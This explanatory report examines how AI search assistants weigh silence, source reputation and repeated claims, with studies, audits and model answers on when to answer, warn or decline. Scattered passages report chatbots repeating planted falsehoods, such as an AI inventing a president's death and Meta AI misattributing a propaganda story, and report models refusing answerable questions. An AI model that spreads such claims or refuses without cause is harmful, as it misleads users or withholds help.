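For her belief to be justified, Victoria must also be sensitive to whether the way her society gathers and spreads news makes these conditions likely to hold. For an assistant, the fifth condition depends on its search. Applying the conditions to three claims gives very different results.

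| Condition | The US president died yesterday | Gnomes crack unless turned | A gunman attacked a shop ten minutes ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody reports on such things | Yes | Hardly anyone | Yes |
| They would discover and publish it | Yes | No | Usually |
| Enough time has passed | Yes | Yes | No |
| No report has appeared | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant would have found a report | Yes, if it searches the news | Perhaps | Perhaps not |

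In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI system told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies, though it could have inferred from the silence of major news organisations that he almost certainly hadn't. Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that all of them would miss a president's death for a day. Their silence then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.001, which reduces even a 50% suspicion that he had died to about 0.1%. The single fake news site that reported the death would have needed extraordinary credibility to outweigh that.

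For the gnome, the probability that no conservator has written about cracking might be 0.98 if the claim is true and 0.99 if it is false. The ratio is 0.99, so the silence is almost no evidence against the claim. The gnome question is too silly to meet the first two conditions. The shooting is too recent to meet the third, which is why breaking news suits hoaxers so well. Within a few hours, silence about the shooting would start to count as evidence.

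Levy (2026), in *Social Epistemic Warrant?*, finds the same limit for serious but minor subjects. Suppose a video argues that the Bronze Age eruption of Santorini happened around 2500 BCE, although scientists had previously dated it to between 1627 and 1600 BCE. A lack of news coverage doesn't give viewers grounds to reject the claim, because journalists might not report a change of expert opinion on something so obscure. Levy thinks this hardly matters, because the news covers the broad scientific claims people base decisions on. This reasoning is reasonable for climate policy, but it gives little help with data voids.

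The fifth condition is also less certain to hold for an assistant than for Victoria. Chen and Koudas found that results can differ widely between two searches on the same day, so one empty search is weak evidence that nothing exists. A model that answers without searching has no information about events after its training data ended. Before treating silence as evidence, an assistant should check that its search can find similar things. If a search for news of a president's death finds no news at all about the president from that day, the search has probably failed.

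Silence is most useful when a record is meant to be complete. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) gives the example of a railway timetable that doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops. A passenger can conclude that the train doesn't stop there, because the timetable is supposed to list every stop. The paper also describes a picnic organiser who says that a colleague, Smith, hasn't said he isn't coming. If nobody has replied yet, this means nothing, but if everyone has replied, Smith is coming. In an experiment with 72 students, people found silence less convincing than a direct statement, and how much less depended on the kind of record. A football team's roster, like the timetable, is meant to be complete, so Daejon Love's victims could have learned a lot from a missing name.

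An assistant could have used the same reasoning on the invented Google update. The consultant doubted it at once, partly because a real update would have brought a flood of messages. In January 2026, the consultant published a fake article about another update, claiming that Google had approved it "between slices of leftover pizza". Google's AI Overviews repeated the story within 24 hours, although no other site had reported it. ChatGPT also repeated it, but added that it didn't match Google's formal communications. Those were the right thing to check, since Google would have announced a real update itself.

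The same inference can also protect a false belief. In another of Bayruns García's examples, Jim, a white worker in 1980s Detroit, hears that the police keep stopping Black drivers for no good reason. He rejects this because he thinks he would have read about it in the newspaper. In the example, the claim is true, but racial injustice has kept the newspaper from covering it. Levy admits that dismissing a good objection to bad science can feel exactly like dismissing a bad objection to good science. The inference is only as reliable as the coverage, so an assistant needs some evidence that the sources it expects to report a claim have covered similar things before.

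### Why reputation depends on the subject

A source's reputation affects the same two probabilities in Bayes' rule, which are how likely it would be to publish a claim like this if it were true and if it were false. Suppose a respected newspaper would report that gnomes crack with probability 0.5 if they do and 0.005 if they don't. The ratio of these probabilities is 100, so its article raises the probability of the claim from 1% to 50%. If the article appears on 1 April, add a 0.1 chance that the newspaper would publish the false claim as a joke. The ratio drops to 4.8, and the probability of the claim to under 5%. A single score for a whole website can't account for the date, and it would also treat a gnome restorer's blog as equally reliable on gnomes and on elections.

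People give a source's reliability a lot of weight. In a separate experiment by Hahn and colleagues, 73 people rated from 0 to 10 how convincing arguments were. Arguments based on a reliable source, such as a research body, averaged 5.58, and those based on an unreliable one, such as street interviews, averaged 3.21. Whether the argument was for or against the claim changed the average by only 0.26.

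Early AI systems seemed to give far more weight to relevance than to scientific references or a neutral tone. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models such as Llama 2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant pairs of web passages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and counted how often each passage's answer won. Scientific references and a neutral tone made little difference or even made a passage win less often. Adding an opening line that said the text was about the question made a passage win substantially more often.

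This would favour fringe pages twice. A close match to the question had already helped the Holocaust denial page rank well in Google, and a model like those tested would then give it extra weight for the same reason. But Wan and colleagues left out web addresses and dates, and told the models to use only the text provided. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model would give more weight to a health agency than to a blog, and the models are now several generations old.

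### Models prefer governments until a stranger repeats himself

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how source names affect the answers of 13 open models from the Qwen, OLMo, Llama and Gemma families. They showed each model two tables about the same person, building or event, which they had invented so that the models couldn't rely on what they already knew. The tables differed in one detail, such as nationality, and the model was asked which detail was right. Schuster and colleagues then added sources, such as an invented civil registry for one table and the user @GrantedMortal7505 for the other, and measured how much the names changed the probability of each answer. The test contained 7,440 pairs of tables, each shown in both orders.

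Overall, the models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individual people and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. All 13 also leaned towards newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers. Favouring users with more followers is risky for obscure questions, because a popular comedian can have more followers than any expert on the subject.

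Repetition was enough to reverse the ranking. The researchers set one government table against social media in three ways and measured how much the models' preferences changed from a baseline with one table on each side.

| What the model saw in favour of the social media answer | Average shift |
|---|---|
| The same user's table, shown twice | 30.0 points |
| Two users' identical tables, shown separately | 33.9 points |
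| One table, with both users named above it | 6.2 points |

In the first two cases, all 13 models came to prefer the social media answer to the government's, but in the third they kept to the government's. The first row should be close to zero by the reasoning about copies, because a person repeating a claim adds nothing. A second user might add something, at least if that user had checked the claim. The models did nearly the reverse, responding strongly to seeing the text again and only weakly to learning that another person agreed.

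The researchers added a warning to the prompt, telling the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This moved answers back towards the government source, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

They then trained one of the smallest models, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer with and without repetition. A frozen copy of the model served as the teacher, and the version in training was the student. With *D* for a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), the penalty was

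0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

The first part preserves the model's usual source preferences. The second, which is weighted four times as heavily, penalizes the model for changing its answer when a table appears twice. The researchers trained the model with newspapers and named people as sources, then tested it on two types of source not used in training, governments and social media users.

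Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55, or by 79.2%, when a government source faced a table with no source. The model's preference for the government fell from 29.6 points to 21.5, which is 72.5% of the original. When the government source faced social media users, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government rose from 3.4 to 9.1.

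These are large improvements for a method that needs few resources, but they come from one small model and a highly simplified test. The models had to pick an answer without reasoning first, and the repeated tables were identical, so deleting duplicates would have worked as well. Web pages, however, repeat one another in different words. The training also made the model treat two users in separate tables more like two users named above a single table. That is an improvement if the second user copied the first, but it makes the model worse if the second user checked independently.

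### Paraphrases and exact probabilities

Repeating a claim in different words also persuades models. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 disputed yes-or-no questions and about nine web passages for each. On a sample of 200 questions, four models received up to ten passages that contradicted their initial answer. The passages came from different web pages in one condition and were rewrites of a single page in the other.

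| Model | Changed its answer after distinct passages | Changed its answer after rewrites of one passage |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Distinct passages worked better on Llama when there were only one or two, but rewrites of a single page overtook them as the number grew. An AI model wrote the rewrites, so they may have been clearer than ordinary web text, which could explain part of the difference. Still, a sensible reader should have found ten different pages much more persuasive than ten versions of one.

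The effect weakened when the model started with one passage on each side. For Llama, distinct passages then had more influence than rewrites, although this did not hold consistently for the smaller models. An assistant that searches for the opposite view may therefore get some protection from repetition. It would find no opposite view on the gnome question, so it would be most exposed to repetition there.

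Asking a model what persuaded it is an unreliable check. When Naphade asked Llama which passage had mattered most to its answer, it named the right one for 26% of questions. Schuster and colleagues asked their models which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the reply significantly contradicted the preference the same model had shown when answering from tables.

More recent models can do the arithmetic almost perfectly when told how the reports are related. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 small puzzles. In each puzzle, two sources made three reports apiece about an unknown yes-or-no fact, and the prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely each source's reports depended on one another. The researchers then calculated how many independent reports would carry as much weight with each model as three agreeing reports from one source.

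| | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct weight | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.70 | 1.27 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.70 | 1.28 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.64 | 2.18 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.67 | 0.78 |

Haiku overcounted, giving three exact copies a weight of 2.9 when the correct weight was 1. Luna undercounted and stayed close to the starting probability. Opus and Sol ran with reasoning on, while Haiku and Luna ran with it off, so the difference between the two pairs may come from the reasoning as much as from the models.

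Shao and colleagues also tried a common remedy, telling the models to use only the earliest report from each source. This reduced Haiku's average squared error by 0.030 when the reports were copies, but raised it by about the same amount when they were independent. Opus and Sol followed the instruction exactly. When the reports were independent, this raised their error by 0.044, because they had been right before and the instruction made them discard good evidence. The instruction therefore helps a model that double counts but hurts one that doesn't.

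Opus and Sol could probably handle ten pages about gnomes correctly if they were told that nine were copies. The hard part is identifying the copies, because real web pages don't show how they depend on one another.

### Ulcers and other times the fringe was right

An assistant that gives fringe claims a 1% starting probability, ignores repetition and trusts institutions will sometimes reject true claims. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall argued that bacteria were a major cause, but many specialists doubted that bacteria could live in the stomach. An assistant asked about this in 1983 would have found two letters in *The Lancet* and decades of textbooks that contradicted them.

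Marshall and Warren were right that bacteria can cause ulcers. In 1984 they reported finding curved bacteria, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, in 58 of 100 patients, including almost all those with ulcers. Marshall then swallowed a culture of the bacteria and developed an inflamed stomach. Other laboratories found the same bacteria, and trials showed that ulcers returned far less often once antibiotics cleared the infection. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for infected ulcer patients, and in 2005 the two men won a Nobel Prize.

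Bayes' rule fits this history quite well. Suppose the claim started with a 1% probability of being true, and three separate findings were each ten times more probable if it was true than if it was false. The first would raise the probability to 9%, the second to 50% and the third to 91%. A low starting probability therefore delays acceptance by only a few good experiments. Articles repeating the 1983 letters would not have raised the probability, however many there were. The gnome damp society could seek acceptance in the same way, by persuading a sceptical surveyor to test its theory.

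The starting probability of 1% wasn't a mistake either, even though the claim proved true. If an assistant assigns a 1% probability to each of a hundred such claims, it should expect about one to be right. People retell Marshall's story because he was right, and few remember the doctors of the same period whose theories failed. The same selection problem makes fringe claims seem right more often than they are.

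A better form of the objection is that waiting for official endorsement delays good answers. An assistant that waited would have kept attributing ulcers to acid and stress until 1994, years after good evidence had emerged for a bacterial cause. An answer that reported the trials would have served patients better. This is a reason to read the evidence behind a fringe claim as well as count who supports it, though reading evidence is harder for a model than recognising the name of a government agency.

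Institutions can also be wrong for reasons other than slow science. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that models should always prefer institutions, and note that lobbyists can capture them and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible about their own treatment. Suppose Jim had phoned the Detroit police to ask whether they stopped Black drivers unfairly. If they would deny it with probability 0.95 when it was true and 0.99 when it was false, their denial would have a likelihood ratio of 0.96 and should barely change his mind. Reports from ten drivers stopped on different nights would be ten separate pieces of evidence, however few followers the drivers had.

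## When to answer, warn or decline

After estimating how likely a claim is to be true, an assistant still has to decide what to tell the user. If it estimates a 6% chance that gnomes crack unless someone turns them, it could answer no, mention the claim along with its doubts, or decline to answer. The best choice depends on what it found and how much harm a wrong answer could do.

### Six kinds of reply

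| Reply | What an assistant might write about gnomes |
|---|---|
| Answer from general knowledge | "Sunlight fades painted clay, so turn the gnome if one side looks paler." |
| Name the source as a joke | "The quarter-turn rule comes from an April Fools' thread on a comedy forum." |
| Correct a false premise | "Gnomes don't cause damp, so turning yours won't dry the wall." |
| Report a claim with its origin | "A small society of gnome owners believes that north-facing gnomes bring in damp." |
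| Say that it found no credible source | "I found no advice on this from anyone who makes or restores gnomes." |
| Decline | "I can't answer that." |

A good answer often combines two or three of these. If nobody has written about turning gnomes, the assistant should say it found no credible source, then add what it knows about paint and sunlight, so the reader can tell an inference from a finding. If there are only jokes, it should identify the joke and add the same facts. If only the society has written about damp, the assistant should attribute the theory to the society and mention the gutters, which are a more likely cause. Once the conservator's article exists, the assistant should answer from it, and needs to mention the forty joke pages only if the person seems to have read one. A false premise can turn up in any of these situations, because it comes from the question.

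Declining is rarely the right reply about gnomes. It suits questions where a mistake could do serious harm and the assistant has nothing reliable to offer, such as the safe dose of a pill that it can't identify. A little arithmetic shows why the stakes matter. Suppose a right answer is worth *b*, a wrong one costs *c*, and declining is worth nothing. If the assistant has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c*, which is positive only when

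*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

A wrong answer about the gnome might do as much harm as a right one does good, so the assistant should answer if it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer about the pill does 19 times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should be at least 95% sure before answering.

An assistant that can't tell whether expert advice exists can still write, "The only pages I found recommending a quarter turn look like jokes, and I found no advice from a restorer." That is true even if the search missed a conservator's article, which would make the claim "No expert has ever written about this" false.

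### Do models notice that evidence is missing?

To report honestly that it found nothing, a model has to detect that the pages it retrieved don't contain the answer. *Sufficient Context*, a 2025 paper by Joren and colleagues, calls a set of passages sufficient if a diligent reader could answer the question from them alone. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, cite its finding that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones. Passages that are on topic but don't contain the answer seem to make a model more likely to guess.

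Chen and colleagues then ran their own test on 12 fairly small open models. Each model received 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, and an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. These five models show the range of results:

| Model | Answered although the passages were insufficient | Refused although the passages were sufficient |
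|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 40.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.7% | 11.7% |
| Zephyr-7B-beta | 82.7% | 3.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M | 99.3% | 0.3% |

Even the most careful model answered two in five of the questions it should have declined. The models that answered fewer of those questions also tended to refuse more questions they could have answered, so some of their caution was indiscriminate. The leading commercial models are far larger and may do better.

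The researchers' remedy is to check the passages before the model writes anything. Their program, RINSE, combines three signals: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model that reads them together treats them as enough. For a question *q* and a set of passages *E*, the score is

*s*(*q*, *E*) = Σ (*h* − *c* − *μ*) / *σ*

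where the sum runs over the three signals. Here *h* is a signal's raw value, *c* corrects it for the number of passages, and *μ* and *σ* put the signals on a common scale so that they count equally.

When RINSE scored two versions of the same example, one with sufficient evidence and one without, it scored the sufficient version higher 83.7% of the time, averaged over six collections of questions. Guessing would give 50%. The best of ten earlier methods reached 74.6%, and a leading commercial model reached 78.4% when asked directly whether the evidence was enough. A RINSE check takes about 36.5 milliseconds, which is fast enough to run on every question, but a developer would still have to choose the score below which the assistant declines.

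Counting how many of a question's words appear in a passage is a poor way to check whether the passage answers it. In one collection, this count separated answerable questions from unrelated ones 99.3% of the time. When people had written the unanswerable questions about the passage itself, it was right only 57.3% of the time.

A source can also be sufficient to answer a question without being true. A diligent reader could answer the gnome question from the comedy thread alone, since it recommends a quarter turn every season. A perfect sufficiency checker would therefore approve the thread and reject the museum's page on fading paint, which gives no interval. The check can help when there are no sources, but an assistant that finds only jokes also needs to judge whether its sources are sincere.

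### When searching makes a model less willing to abstain

When evidence is missing, searching more can make things worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool. Half of the 1,188 questions were answerable. The rest had answers nobody knows (who won the 2030 World Cup), relied on a false assumption (how many eggs tigers lay) or lacked a necessary detail (the capital of Georgia, which could be the country or the US state). A model abstained correctly if it withheld a direct answer by admitting ignorance, asking for clarification or explaining why the question had no answer.

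With search, average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. More than half of that fall came from one small model, Hermes 3 3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi-K2, improved slightly. For most of these models, then, search brought a large gain in accuracy and a small loss in correct abstention. It is more worrying that they failed to abstain on about half of the unanswerable questions with or without search. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may differ.

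Models also abstained more often when the search results included what Xie and colleagues call negative evidence, such as a page explaining that nobody knows the answer. One published sentence from a conservator saying that nobody has measured how often gnomes need turning might therefore help an assistant abstain.

Models also answer from pages about something slightly different. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes a test of six chatbots on 2,100 questions from the same day's BBC News reports. Of the 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from failing to find relevant pages and 32.7% from using a related page that reported different facts. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the model found an English industry website with a range of 10–12% and answered 10%. Readers may get little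 or no sign that such an answer comes from a different source.

AI assistants may endorse fewer false claims if they have to end with a verdict and can choose "cannot verify". In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) tested models on facts that had changed since their training, such as which club a footballer plays for. Most of their prompts required a final line with a verdict, including "cannot verify" as an option. This line cut the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna endorsed false claims by 17.5 percentage points. The permission to be unsure may explain the improvement, but so may the need to commit to a verdict.

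The other measure is to open the page before answering. Luna answered from search snippets alone in 53.6% of cases where it used its own web search. In a controlled test of seven setups, 6.4% of snippet-only answers were out of date, compared with 1.3% of answers that cited a page the model had opened. Harder questions may explain some of the difference, but opening the gnome thread could at least reveal that it is on a comedy forum.

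### Noticing a false premise is only half the job

The Stanford researchers also altered one detail in some of their questions, for instance by attributing a statement to the wrong person. Four leading models that had scored between 88% and 96% under normal conditions scored between 19.0% (GPT-5) and 70.0% (Grok 4) on the altered questions.

Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false premises but gave the right final answer to only 55% of the questions. Claude 4.5 Sonnet flagged 78% and answered 46% correctly. Grok 4 flagged 59% but scored highest because its search often found the correct facts. The questions were multiple choice, which may have led some models to pick an option even after flagging the error.

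A good correction includes the fact the person was looking for. Someone who asks how many eggs tigers lay should learn that tigers don't lay eggs and that they usually give birth to two to four cubs.

False premises about major news may be easier to handle. In July 2026, researchers asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that all six chatbots and Google's AI Overview corrected the premise. Many journalists had covered the attack, but they rarely cover the subject of a planted question.

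### Refusals fell to zero

To judge an assistant's caution, developers need to track refusals as well as errors, because an assistant that never answers makes no errors. NewsGuard's monthly audits tracked both. *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten leading chatbots declined to answer 31% of NewsGuard's prompts in August 2024 and none in August 2025, while the share of answers that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. NewsGuard attributes the change to web search, which led chatbots to answer from unreliable sites when they would previously have declined.

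According to NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, each audit covered ten false claims spreading online and used the same neutral, leading and malign prompts as the company's test of claims from the Pravda network.

In the same NewsGuard (2025) figures, the combined rate of false answers and non-responses fell from 49% to 35%, so correct refutations rose from 51% to 65%. In effect, the 31 points of refusals became 14 points of correct answers and 17 points of false ones. By the earlier formula, this change did more good than harm only if a correct answer does more than 1.2 times as much good as a false one does harm. That might be true for a football rumour, but it probably isn't for a false claim about a medicine.

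Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that answering more prompts and searching the web made chatbots more useful and accurate for some questions. An audit that tests chatbots only on false claims would miss most of that benefit.

### How solid is the doubling?

The fall in refusals is much clearer than the rise in errors. This table combines the yearly comparison, MediaPost's *NewsGuard Launches Monitor To Measure AI-Powered Misinformation* (which covers the first monthly audit), NewsGuard's report for June 2025 and NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025).

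| Audit | Repeated the false claim | Gave no answer | Refuted the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| First monthly audit, 2024 | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 28% | 12% | 60% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

The error rate rose from 20% to 35% between July and August 2025 alone. Each audit used only ten claims, so a few hard ones could change the result substantially. A comparison starting with the first audit would have shown a smaller rise, from 30% to 35%.

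Results for individual chatbots also suggest that the drop in refusals doesn't fully explain the errors. The Decoder reports that Perplexity refuted every false claim in August 2024 but repeated false claims 46.67% of the time a year later, so its new errors did not replace refusals. In August 2025, no chatbot declined any prompt, and Claude repeated false claims in 10% of its answers. That is only three of 30 answers, but it suggests that an assistant can answer everything without a high error rate.

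NewsGuard's scoring is poorly suited to data voids. It counts a reply such as "I do not have enough context to make a judgment" as a failure, even if the reply accurately describes what the chatbot found. This is fair when a fact-check is available, but less fair during the first hours of a rumour. A chatbot that declines to write propaganda for a malign user, without refuting the claim, would apparently fail too. NewsGuard defends its strictness by arguing that refusals "created the illusion of safety but left users in the dark". It also sells testing services to AI companies and, according to its own product description, a competing assistant that draws on its fact-checks.

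Figures from 2026 suggest some improvement since August 2025. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported that 11 chatbots repeated falsehoods more than 28% of the time in January. In the July test that included the monastery question, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. The chatbots refuted about three-quarters of the claims. That test had no prompts designed to produce misinformation, so its result isn't directly comparable with those of the earlier audits.

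Google objected that such queries are rare and that many of the supposed failures gave useful context and links. The first objection limits what the test shows about everyday use. The second is partly fair, because NPR counted partly correct answers as failures when it calculated how often chatbots refuted a claim.

The same test shows that a system that often declines to answer can still answer badly. Microsoft's Bing showed an AI summary for under half of the questions, while Google showed one for all but three. Most of Google's summaries refuted the claim, but most of Bing's did not. Bing apparently withheld summaries for reasons that had little to do with whether they would be right.

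### Warnings in the sixth paragraph

An assistant can answer with a warning instead of answering plainly or declining, and where the warning appears can matter as much as whether there is one. When researchers asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in France had stayed there illegally, Meta AI attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Pro-Russian sites had spread a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation, and it repeated this at the end. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such a caveat is better than none but doubted that it excuses the paragraphs before it.

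A safer answer would have opened with the doubt: "I can't confirm this story, and I can't find it on *Le Point*'s website." A reader who stopped after that sentence would still have the most important information.

Warnings also lose their value if every answer carries one. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 answers rest on bad sources. If all 1,000 carry the same warning, readers can't tell which 50 to distrust. Readers have a reason to heed the warnings if the assistant instead puts them on 40 of those 50 answers and on 38 of the other 950. About half of the answers with a warning then rest on bad sources, compared with only about 1% of those without one.

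It is still unclear how many warnings people will tolerate before they stop reading them, and the NPR and NewsGuard tests didn't measure readers' reactions. For now, the more visible problem is that too few of the answers that need warnings have them. In the experiment by Guerra and colleagues, only 27% of the answers that used a planted page carried a warning, and Google's banner for low-quality results appeared on about one in 5,000 queries before it disappeared. A sensible developer would add warnings to answers that rest on a single unverified source and remove them from answers to routine questions, such as how to boil an egg.

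Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, recommends that users ask a chatbot to go back over the evidence and sources and summarise them. He told NPR that the second answer is usually better. This is one expert's experience, and the method may not work for a false claim that the model learned in training.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises two that bear directly on bad sources. Honesty and transparency include being truthful about what the model knows and is uncertain about. Facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand,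 choose and act for themselves.

These values support correcting a false premise and then leaving the decision to the user. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that the model should consider how someone might respond to relevant information or overlooked consequences, and that it risks paternalism if it privately decides what people "really" want. The model should tell the gnome owner with a wet wall that the gutters are the more likely cause, but it shouldn't withhold the society's theory because the owner might believe it.

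In August 2026, OpenAI referred NPR to a line on disputed claims in the version then in force. It instructed the assistant to use reliable sources and emphasise "positions with the strongest scientific support". This works when sources differ in quality, but it helps less in a data void, where no position has scientific support and the right answer may be that nobody has checked.

Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz describes OpenAI's as principles and rules of action, and Anthropic's as centred on character and virtue. Outsiders can check rules more easily, but a model with good character might better handle a question that no rule anticipated. The difference may matter less than how well either company trains its models on hard cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the Model Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so a model can't learn from them how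 to make difficult choices.

An Anthropic spokesperson told NPR that Claude is designed to note when claims are disputed, when sources conflict and when a source may have a particular viewpoint. This is sound advice for real disputes, but a model could apply it too widely and present an Onion joke about eating rocks as one side of a medical disagreement. Claude also falls short of this aim in practice. In NPR's test, state-aligned sources appeared more often in the Claude answers that failed to refute a false story than in those that refuted it.

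### Expert consensus and the policing of opinion

When experts agree, an assistant has good reason to follow them. Many of them have checked the claim separately, and a scientist who could prove the others wrong would have a strong incentive to publish. The person asking usually can't repeat the experiments, and the assistant can't either. Models are also easily swayed by repetition and by pages that closely match the question, so an assistant that overruled toxicologists after reading ten web pages would usually be wrong.

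This argument covers fewer questions than it seems to. Experts have no consensus on how often to turn gnomes, and an assistant shouldn't treat their silence as agreement. It also shouldn't treat agreement among web pages as expert consensus, because it could then repeat a government's position. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern in other countries with little media freedom.

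The case against policing opinion starts with the fact that only a few companies run the leading assistants. If one newspaper refuses to discuss an idea, readers can buy another, but one company's rule can shape the answers that hundreds of millions of people get. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI embraced "intellectual freedom", the idea that AI should let people explore and debate without arbitrary restrictions. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes OpenAI's view that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda."

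Data voids provide a practical argument for the same conclusion. If an assistant refuses to answer a question about gnome damp, the person will probably search for the phrase and find a first page of results from the society, the only people willing to talk about it.

A company's assistant can discuss every opinion without treating every factual claim as equally likely. *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a 2024 critique, argues that presenting "both sides" creates false equivalences and that a model should separate facts from values. For example, the assistant should plainly answer whether a gnome can make a wall damp, because that is a factual question, but it should not try to settle whether gnomes spoil the look of a street, which is a matter of taste.

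Words such as "safe" are harder to handle because they combine the size of a risk with a view about how much risk is acceptable. An assistant can give the size of the risk, say how well researchers know it, and let the person who will take the risk decide whether it is acceptable. On balance, an assistant should follow experts on facts they have checked, report who disagrees and why, and decline only when an answer would do harm.

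### "How many rocks should I eat each day?"

A good answer might read:

> You shouldn't eat any rocks, because they can break your teeth, choke you or block your gut. The advice to eat one small rock a day comes from a 2021 article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper. If you have swallowed a stone and have stomach pain, vomiting or trouble breathing, you need medical help now.

The first word answers the question, so a reader who stops there is safe. The assistant doesn't need a source about eating rocks every day, because doctors have written plenty about swallowed objects. Replying that it found no credible source would make a well-understood danger seem uncertain.

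Naming the joke is useful because many people who ask this question have probably seen it. The final sentence is for the few who ask because someone has already swallowed a stone. A longer list of warnings about diet and digestion would only make that sentence easier to miss.

### "Is Norvilane safe?"

Suppose Norvilane is a new supplement, and the only pages about it are its maker's website and two reviews that copy the maker's wording. The assistant could write:

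> I don't know whether Norvilane is safe. I found no trials or health agency advice, only the maker's website and two reviews that repeat it. The maker promises "no side effects" but gives no evidence. If you send me the ingredients and doses, I can look them up. It's best to show the label to a pharmacist before taking any, especially if you are pregnant, have liver or kidney disease, or take other medicines.

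Here the assistant declines to answer the main question but still suggests something the person can do. The copied reviews add no evidence, and the lack of safety warnings doesn't show that the supplement is safe, because the US Food and Drug Administration doesn't approve supplements before they are sold and it might take years for anyone to notice a rare side effect.

A bare refusal would leave the person with only the maker's website. The assistant can instead look up the ingredients, because researchers may have studied each of them under its ordinary name even if nobody has studied Norvilane. Such research wouldn't prove the product safe, since ingredients can interact and labels can be wrong. Suggesting a pharmacist is useful here because a pharmacist can check the label against the person's other medicines, which the assistant can't do without knowing what they are.

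### "Why is the government hiding our water tests?"

Suppose a residents' group in a small town has posted this accusation, and no journalist has looked into it. The assistant could write:

> I found no evidence that anyone is hiding the tests, but I can't rule it out. The claim comes from one residents' group, which mentions a report from March without linking to it. The water company has published its results up to 2025, and I couldn't find any for 2026. They may be late, someone may be withholding them, or my search may have missed them. You can ask the company and the regulator for them in writing, or pay an independent laboratory to test your tap water.

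Asking "why" presupposes that the government is hiding something, so an assistant that offered motives would be accepting the accusation. Flatly denying the accusation would also go beyond the evidence. Governments do sometimes mislead people about water. In 2015, officials in Flint, Michigan, assured residents that their water was safe while lead was getting into it. An assistant that dismissed every such accusation as a conspiracy theory would have been wrong about Flint.

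In the monastery case, journalists had established what happened, so the assistant could reject the premise outright. Here nobody has established why the results are missing, so the answer separates their absence from the three possible explanations for it. It also suggests asking the company for the results, which could help to show which explanation is right. If the company sends them within a week, they were probably just late. If it refuses without giving a reason, the residents' suspicion deserves more weight than before.
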